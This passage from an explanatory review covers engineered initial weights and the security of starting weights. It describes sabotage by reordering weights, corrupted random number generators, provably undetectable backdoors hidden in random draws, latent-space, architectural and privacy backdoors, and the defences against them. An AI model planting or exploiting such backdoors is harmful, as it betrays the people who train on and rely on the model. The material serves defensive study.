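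A follow-up project, *SCA2*, is extending the method to transformers. In the first experiments, a small transformer completes equations such as "red + blue = purple". Labels on about 0.12% of the equations were enough to move red to the chosen direction in the residual stream, and accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the ordinary model's. The anchor alone also moved other colours toward that direction, so the researchers again needed a term to push them away. They have not yet reported what happens when they remove red from the transformer. They plan to anchor operations such as addition next and later to move to language models, where the leading candidate for a safety-relevant target is sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

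Built-in concepts can work in much larger models if the architecture enforces them. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a language model whose final predictions must all pass through a layer of concepts. The layer makes it easier to see which concepts feed into a prediction, but it doesn't constrain how the transformer beneath it learns to compute them.

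### Guiding what each example teaches

The interpretability company Goodfire wants to influence the mechanisms a model learns without deciding on them beforehand. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this "intentional design" and rejects writing networks by hand or building in human heuristics. Goodfire plans to work out what a model would learn from each training example, then keep only the intended part. For instance, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang should get better at maths without starting to talk like a pirate.

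Goodfire regards this as compatible with the Bitter Lesson, because the method uses more computation to guide training and leaves the solution to be learned. Goodfire also warns against fighting gradient descent. If developers simply delete the "pirate" direction from each update, the model learns another way to express the same style. If a mechanism planted in the initial weights conflicts with the training data, designers should likewise expect training to bypass it.

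Goodfire's first demonstration, *Features as Rewards*, used probes to detect false claims and to reward a 12-billion-parameter Google model for correcting or retracting them. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could not raise its reward by changing its own activations to evade detection. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Most of the reduction came from inserting corrections while the model was writing, and Goodfire attributes only 10 percentage points to the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. The probes still worked on the trained model, which is encouraging for using interpretability both to train a model and to check it.

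This result is relevant to safety and comes from a fairly large model, but it shows a change in how often a behaviour occurs without establishing which mechanism produces that behaviour. Goodfire expects most of the early benefits to come after pretraining, when a model already has concepts to work with, whereas Ray and speck1447 would intervene before the model has learned any.

### What would count as success?

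A planted safety mechanism would need to pass several tests. All but one of them have at least a partial precedent.

| Requirement | A suitable test | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the mechanism | Change its output and see whether behaviour changes to match | A planted layer in Mamba developed the intended copying operation, judged from its attention maps |
| Removal has the predicted effect | State the expected damage before removing it | Red in the colour autoencoders |
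| No duplicates exist elsewhere | Remove it, then search for the ability and try to retrain it | Biology in the Wikipedia model, which was slow to return |
| The result holds at scale | Repeat the tests in large language models | None for a planted mechanism |
| It survives fine-tuning | Repeat the tests after ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning | A compiled letter counter, under some training conditions |

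Nobody has shown any of these for a safety-relevant trait introduced through initial weights. The results in the second and third rows come from methods that applied pressure throughout training, and the Mamba and letter-counting experiments used artificial tasks.

The closest results for a real safety concern involve hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds new experts to a pretrained mixture-of-experts model, concentrates hazardous knowledge in them during further training, and deletes them before release. Later training improved the model's general abilities without restoring much of the hazardous knowledge. This partly meets the requirements on removal and fine-tuning, but again through training rather than the starting weights.

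Removing knowledge is also an easier goal than building in honesty. Deleted experts can't affect the model's behaviour, so the remaining risk is that the knowledge exists elsewhere in the model or returns. An honesty mechanism has to stay in the model and control what the model says, including in situations its designers never tested.

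## Can tampered initial weights harm the people who train on them?

Anyone who supplies part of a network's starting point can tamper with it. The most basic part is the random number generator, the software that draws the random weights. Some people instead download a file of "random" weights, for example to repeat someone else's experiment exactly. Other teams start from trained weights, using either a small model that they enlarge (model growth) or a full checkpoint, the saved weights of a finished model, that they fine-tune.

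A user who suspects that random weights have been tampered with can draw new ones, because random weights aren't supposed to contain anything useful. Discarding trained weights would mean losing what makes them valuable. Trained weights are also easier to attack, because they can already contain a finished backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger with a specially prepared input. Anything hidden in random weights has to look random and usually has to survive the whole of training.

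### Sabotage by reordering

Sabotage is easier than a backdoor because the attacker only has to make training go badly. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) did this by drawing the weights with He and colleagues' rule and then only rearranging them, which left the mean, variance and overall distribution of each layer's weights unchanged.

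Accuracy fell to about 50% from more than 90% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten categories), from more than 98% on handwritten digits, and from 65% on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. The attack needs no access to the training data. It also worked with other optimizers, learning rates and initialization rules.

The attack works by switching neurons off. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative, and the brightness values in an image are normally all positive, so a neuron with mostly negative weights outputs zero for almost every image. It then receives no gradient, so training can't repair it, whereas most planted structure has to withstand gradient descent. Grosse and colleagues arranged the weights to leave only four or eight neurons active in a layer, when about 12 were enough to learn Fashion-MNIST normally. The victim believes the network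 has hundreds of working neurons, but it can learn only what a tiny network could.

The sabotage has to be thorough. In a cruder version of the attack, some fully connected networks failed to learn, while others took longer to train but still reached normal accuracy. Grosse and colleagues conclude that a network can recover as long as its neurons have some chance of being updated.

Someone who knew what to look for could easily find the reordering. Suppose a neuron has 784 inputs and its weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average of its weights should be within about σ/28 of zero. If the reordering gave the neuron only negative weights, their average would be about −0.8σ, roughly 22 times further from zero than chance would explain. Checking only the mean and variance of the whole layer would not reveal the reordering.

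To see whether victims would get useful advice, Grosse and colleagues also read the answers to 115 questions about failing neural networks on two programming forums. Most answers blamed a bug, the data or the design of the model. Only four might have helped someone discover the attack. Three of those concerned networks that weren't learning at all or whose loss was exploding, but under the attack, the loss appears to fall fairly normally.

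Very small networks resist the reordering because chance differences between a few weights matter too much, but the researchers found another attack for them. They did not test transformers. The same trick might do less damage there, because a transformer's residual stream would carry information past a layer that had gone silent.

### Corrupting the source of random numbers

Computers normally produce "random" numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from a single number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who knows the seed can work out the initial weights, the order of the training examples and every other supposedly random choice. An attacker who controls the generator can also decide what those choices are.

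*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined how popular machine learning libraries generate random numbers. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's store of unpredictable events, such as the timing of key presses, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the clock. Keras uses a fixed piece of text by default, and JAX requires the user to supply a seed. Most of the libraries test whether a seed gives the same numbers each time, but few test whether those numbers follow the intended distribution. Some also depend on several layers of other software, any of which an attacker might corrupt.

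For initial weights, a predictable seed is much less dangerous than a corrupted generator. Knowing a network's starting weights doesn't let an attacker change them, though it might help the attacker pass hidden traits to the network through subliminal learning. A corrupted generator could give sabotaged weights to everyone who installs the library that contains it.

Prabhu and colleagues propose a defence called RNGGuard, which searches a library's code for every function that depends on random numbers. When the program runs, RNGGuard's static mode replaces unsafe calls with versions that use a safe seed. Its dynamic mode also tests the numbers and gives a warning if a sample of 100 would be very unlikely under the intended distribution.

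RNGGuard slowed the training of a small image classifier. One pass through the training data took 15 seconds without it, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. In a second experiment, with a form of training that protects the privacy of the data, a pass took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 with full testing. Running the tests alongside training reduced this to 374 seconds, and testing only every tenth sequence reduced it to 108. The dynamic mode warns when the probability of a sample is below 1%, so about one untampered sample in a hundred should also trigger a warning.

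To test the defence, Prabhu and colleagues altered PyTorch's initialization function so that it returned evenly spread weights when the user had asked for a normal distribution. RNGGuard detected the change and restored the function. Grosse and colleagues' attack would be harder to detect. The dynamic test compares values with a distribution and ignores their positions, so reordering a full set of weights wouldn't affect the result. Testing 100 neighbouring weights might reveal that they were all negative, but only if the test ran after the reordering.

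### A backdoor in the random draws

A backdoor can be more useful to an attacker than sabotage, because the victim keeps using the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, for instance to the last digits of the loan amount.

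They proved that someone can add such a backdoor to any classifier by hiding a check for a digital signature inside it. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof requires only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. But someone who inspects the weights may find the signature check.

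Another of their results bears directly on initialization, because the attacker tampers with nothing except the random draws. It concerns a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, whose output is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m · x + b_m)).

Here x is the input. The vectors g and the numbers b are random and never change, and training sets only the weights w. An honest trainer draws each g from a normal distribution. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but contains a hidden regularity: for one secret vector s, every product g · s is close to a whole number plus a half. Since

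cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt),

adding s to an input reverses the sign of practically every term, and so reverses the decision.

No efficient method can tell this network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption. Even if the bank in their example chose the data, prescribed the training method and demanded proof that the company had followed it, the bank would still be vulnerable unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

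The result is limited because the tampered layer is never trained, whereas ordinary training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in random starting weights could survive ordinary training. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

A backdoor in a finished model can provably survive further training, because any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent doesn't change it. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably notice that it learned nothing.

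### From proof to working code

The lattice-based backdoor had no reference implementation for four years. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) provides one, written in Python with standard numerical libraries. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a model without the backdoor. Adding the secret key changed 86.9% of the backdoored model's decisions, and more than 99% under a stricter setting. Adding a random key changed about half, as expected by chance. None of the paper's six statistical tests distinguished the two models.

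This shows that the attack doesn't need specialized tools, but not that the backdoor is undetectable in practice. The inputs had at most 128 numbers each, and Collins and colleagues point out that nobody has shown the underlying problem to be hard at that size. They ran standard statistical comparisons rather than a determined search for the backdoor, and they did not test whether it survives further training. They also note that repeated use could expose an attacker, because the same change would keep appearing in the records of submitted inputs.

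Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key to the 2022 construction can efficiently find input changes that work better than those made with the key. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out this weakness to them. The 2022 backdoor is therefore hidden but gives its owner no special power. The 2026 paper presents a construction for deep networks and proves that its key does give such power.

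It requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training and compresses n input numbers into m, with m much smaller than n. The later layers can learn, as long as they don't stretch some distances far more than others. The attacker chooses the first layer's matrix A together with a secret pattern z so that Az is almost zero. Then

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the network gives nearly the same output for two clearly different inputs. A system that compares photographs by their outputs could then be made to report a false match.

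The disguise is stronger than in the earlier work. The distribution of tampered matrices is so close to that of honest ones that even unlimited computing power could rarely tell which kind a given matrix was. The remaining difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, is roughly √(m/n). Bogdanov and colleagues measure the value of the key by comparing how closely two outputs can match with and without it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guaranteed advantage is

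2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With 10,000 inputs, 100 outputs and β = 1, the advantage is about 10²⁷ and the detectable difference about 0.1.

Their demonstration was on a much less favourable scale, compressing the 784 pixels of each Fashion-MNIST picture into 256 numbers. By the same rough formulas, the guaranteed advantage is only about 0.02, where anything below 1 is no advantage, and the detectable difference could be as large as 0.6. The proof therefore guarantees little about this network. In preliminary tests on a single layer, however, four standard search methods found nothing close to the planted solution, which suggests that the real advantage is much greater than the guaranteed one.

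Both hidden structures last because the design keeps the layer that contains them fixed. Neither experiment shows what would happen in an ordinary network, where every weight can change. The attention patterns that Ma and colleagues put in W_Q and W_K soon disappeared in such a network. A backdoor that depends on a precise relation among thousands of weights might be at least as fragile, although training on clean data would not specifically penalize it.

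### Backdoors added after training

An attacker who controls a full checkpoint can avoid the problem by waiting until training ends. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, did this with a ResNet and a vision transformer. They strengthened a direction that the trained network already used to distinguish two categories, then designed a change to the input that pushed images along that direction. The attack matters to anyone who starts from somebody else's checkpoint, although it does not target initialization itself.

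In 16 tests on photographs and medical images, the altered inputs fooled the backdoored models 85% to 100% of the time. The same inputs often fooled the original models. In one test, the original model classified altered images of cars as trucks 91% of the time, compared with 95% for the backdoored model. In another, the success rate rose from almost zero to 89% after the backdoor was added. Accuracy on normal images usually fell by less than five percentage points, but fell by nine in one case.

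Eggen and colleagues report that none of the standard defences, including five further passes of training, removed the backdoor without ruining the model. Limiting the size of the weights came close in one test, cutting the backdoor's success rate from 88% to 35%, not far above the 27% that the same inputs achieved against the original model. The researchers believe nobody could reliably detect the change from the weights, but they haven't proved it. The proofs for random weights don't carry over to trained weights, because no one can describe exactly how trained weights are distributed.

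### Backdoors that survive fresh weights

Replacing every weight doesn't remove a backdoor built into the architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues added a path with no trainable weights from an image classifier's input to a later layer. The path has no effect on ordinary images, but when a small checkerboard appears in the corner, the path sends a signal large enough to overwhelm the rest of the network.

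They compared the architectural backdoor with two backdoors stored in weights, one planted through altered training data and one written into the weights by hand. When a user fine-tuned the models on a new set of traffic signs, the hand-written backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and the other faded slowly. Training from scratch with fresh weights removed both. The architectural backdoor survived both fine-tuning and retraining. After full retraining on photographs of celebrities, the checkerboard made the network identify every face as Will Smith.

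*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, reports a later experiment in which Langford and colleagues replaced all the weights in a backdoored network and retrained it on clean ImageNet data. Their architectural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor stored in the weights succeeded less than 2% of the time.

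In principle, anyone who reads a model's code can see an architectural backdoor, but Childress and colleagues report that only 37% of professional reviewers in Langford and colleagues' study noticed an added component. Software that converts a model for a particular chip can also insert a backdoor, which then doesn't appear in the original code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any design with a direct path from input to output that contains no trainable weights. Their own backdoor couldn't control which wrong answer the network gave.

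### What a small model can pass on

Model growth falls between these cases, because a large network inherits trained weights from a small one and then usually trains for a long time. Whether a backdoor in the small model remains depends on that training.

The fine-tuning results give some idea of what to expect. Clean training data don't contain the trigger, so nothing in the loss pushes directly against the backdoor. It can still fade, though. Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned two weight backdoors, and both faded. Eggen and colleagues' backdoor may have lasted better because it used a direction that the model needed for its normal task. Neither team enlarged its models, so these results are only indirect evidence.

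A backdoor's chance of surviving also depends on how much training follows the small model's growth. Meituan trained LongCat-Flash's small model only briefly before growing it, so a backdoor in it would have had to survive almost the entire run. A small model trained for a long time and grown shortly before release would be much more likely to pass on a backdoor.

### Starting weights that steal training data

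Tampered weights can also expose a victim's training data. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr showed that an attacker can alter a pretrained model so that fine-tuning stores individual training examples in its weights. Someone who later obtains the fine-tuned model can reconstruct those examples. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on patient records and then shared it could expose those records.

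This is possible because of how gradient descent updates a neuron. If x is the neuron's input, the change to its incoming weights is

−ε × (slope of the loss for the neuron's weighted sum) × x.

The change is therefore a scaled copy of x. Normally thousands of examples add their copies together and none can be recovered. But if only one example ever activates the neuron, the difference between the neuron's weights before and after training is a scaled copy of that example's input. An attacker who supplied the initial weights needs only the trained weights to compute this difference. Ordinary random weights don't give an attacker control over which examples activate a neuron, so the threat comes from people who distribute trained models.

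Differential privacy is the standard protection against such leaks. It limits how much any one training example can affect an update and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. Feng and Tramèr found that tampered weights let an attacker extract nearly as much as the formal guarantee allows. Some developers accept a loose guarantee because known attacks extract much less than it allows, but that reasoning fails if they don't trust the starting weights.

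The protection also depends on noise that nobody can predict. Prabhu and colleagues found that one part of TensorFlow's software for private training takes its seed from the server's clock. An attacker who knew the starting time to within ten seconds would have only about ten million seeds to try, and could then subtract the noise. Opacus, a library for private training in PyTorch, offers a secure random number generator but uses an ordinary one by default. A privacy auditing tool reported about as many problems with the secure generator as without it, so a user could not have detected the difference from its results.

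Architectural backdoors can threaten privacy too. Companies often process requests from several users in one batch. Childress and colleagues describe work by Küchler and colleagues in which hidden connections let one user read or change the answers meant for another.

### What a careful user can do

The simplest defence against a tampered file of random weights is to draw the weights locally, which takes almost no compute. Users who want only the architecture of a downloaded model can remove any backdoor in its weights the same way. This doesn't help if the local library is corrupt or the architecture contains a backdoor, and it doesn't work for people who need trained weights.

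Publishing the seed helps when one party does the training and another has to trust the result. Given the seed, the software and its settings, anyone can recompute the initial weights and compare them with the ones the trainer claims to have used. This comparison would detect Grosse and colleagues' reordering and Goldwasser and colleagues' altered draws. The trainer can commit to a seed by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it before training and revealing the seed afterwards, which prevents the trainer from switching seeds in between.

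A few practical details decide whether the check works:

- PyTorch uses different generators on ordinary processors and graphics chips, so the record has to include the hardware and the software version as well as the seed.
- If both parties use the same corrupted library, they will get the same corrupted weights. Someone should repeat the calculation with independently written software.
- Initial weights and privacy noise need separate seeds. Publishing the seed for the noise would let anyone remove it.

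A dishonest trainer could still try many seeds and commit to the most useful one. Trying a million seeds gives a good chance of finding a property that one start in a million has, but it is nowhere near enough to produce Grosse and colleagues' arrangement by luck. In a layer of 16 weights, the chance of getting the eight smallest in eight chosen places is one in 12,870, and it shrinks extremely fast as layers grow. But natural variation between runs, like the differences among McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT, may be enough for some purposes. An attacker able to train many models could pick one with a convenient weakness, and its seed would pass every check.

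Preventing this requires that the trainer not be able to choose the seed alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Another option is for the trainer to prove that the sampling was correct. There are methods for proving that a whole training run followed the rules, but they take much more computation than the run itself. They also require the customer to know which training method to ask for, and a customer who is paying for expertise may not.

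For trained weights, the main defence is a record of where they came from. A fingerprint of the file shows that nobody has changed it since its developer published it. A check like Shravan's, that every copied weight matches the saved one, would also catch a substitution at a growth step. These checks don't show that the developer was honest or had clean data and software. Where the small model needs little training, a team can train its own instead of trusting another developer's.

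| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing weights locally | Tampered files of random weights | Corrupt libraries, architectural backdoors, all trained weights |
| Committing to a seed | Weights that don't match the agreed random draw | A seed chosen for its effects, corrupt software that everyone shares |
| Choosing the seed jointly | Selection of a convenient seed | Tampering with the data or with later training |
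| Recording a model's origin | Substitution after publication | Backdoors that the original developer planted or inherited |

Some protection is possible even if a model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's outputs, so that very small changes to the input no longer affect the result. It works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the model less accurate. It wouldn't help against Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, which makes the model insensitive to large changes in the input.

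### Known incidents

Attackers have already targeted the software and files that AI developers share. Childress and colleagues list a hijacked component in test versions of PyTorch in December 2022 and models containing malicious software on the sharing site Hugging Face in February 2024. They don't describe either incident as involving tampered initial weights. Both show that attackers can reach the places where initial weights come from, but these attackers used ordinary malicious code, which was a more direct way to do harm.

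Architectural backdoors may also be in circulation. A commercial scanner checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings of all kinds, in 51,700 models. It flagged an architectural backdoor in one public model, which plays a simple football game. Childress and colleagues treat such cases as suspicious rather than as confirmed attacks, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.
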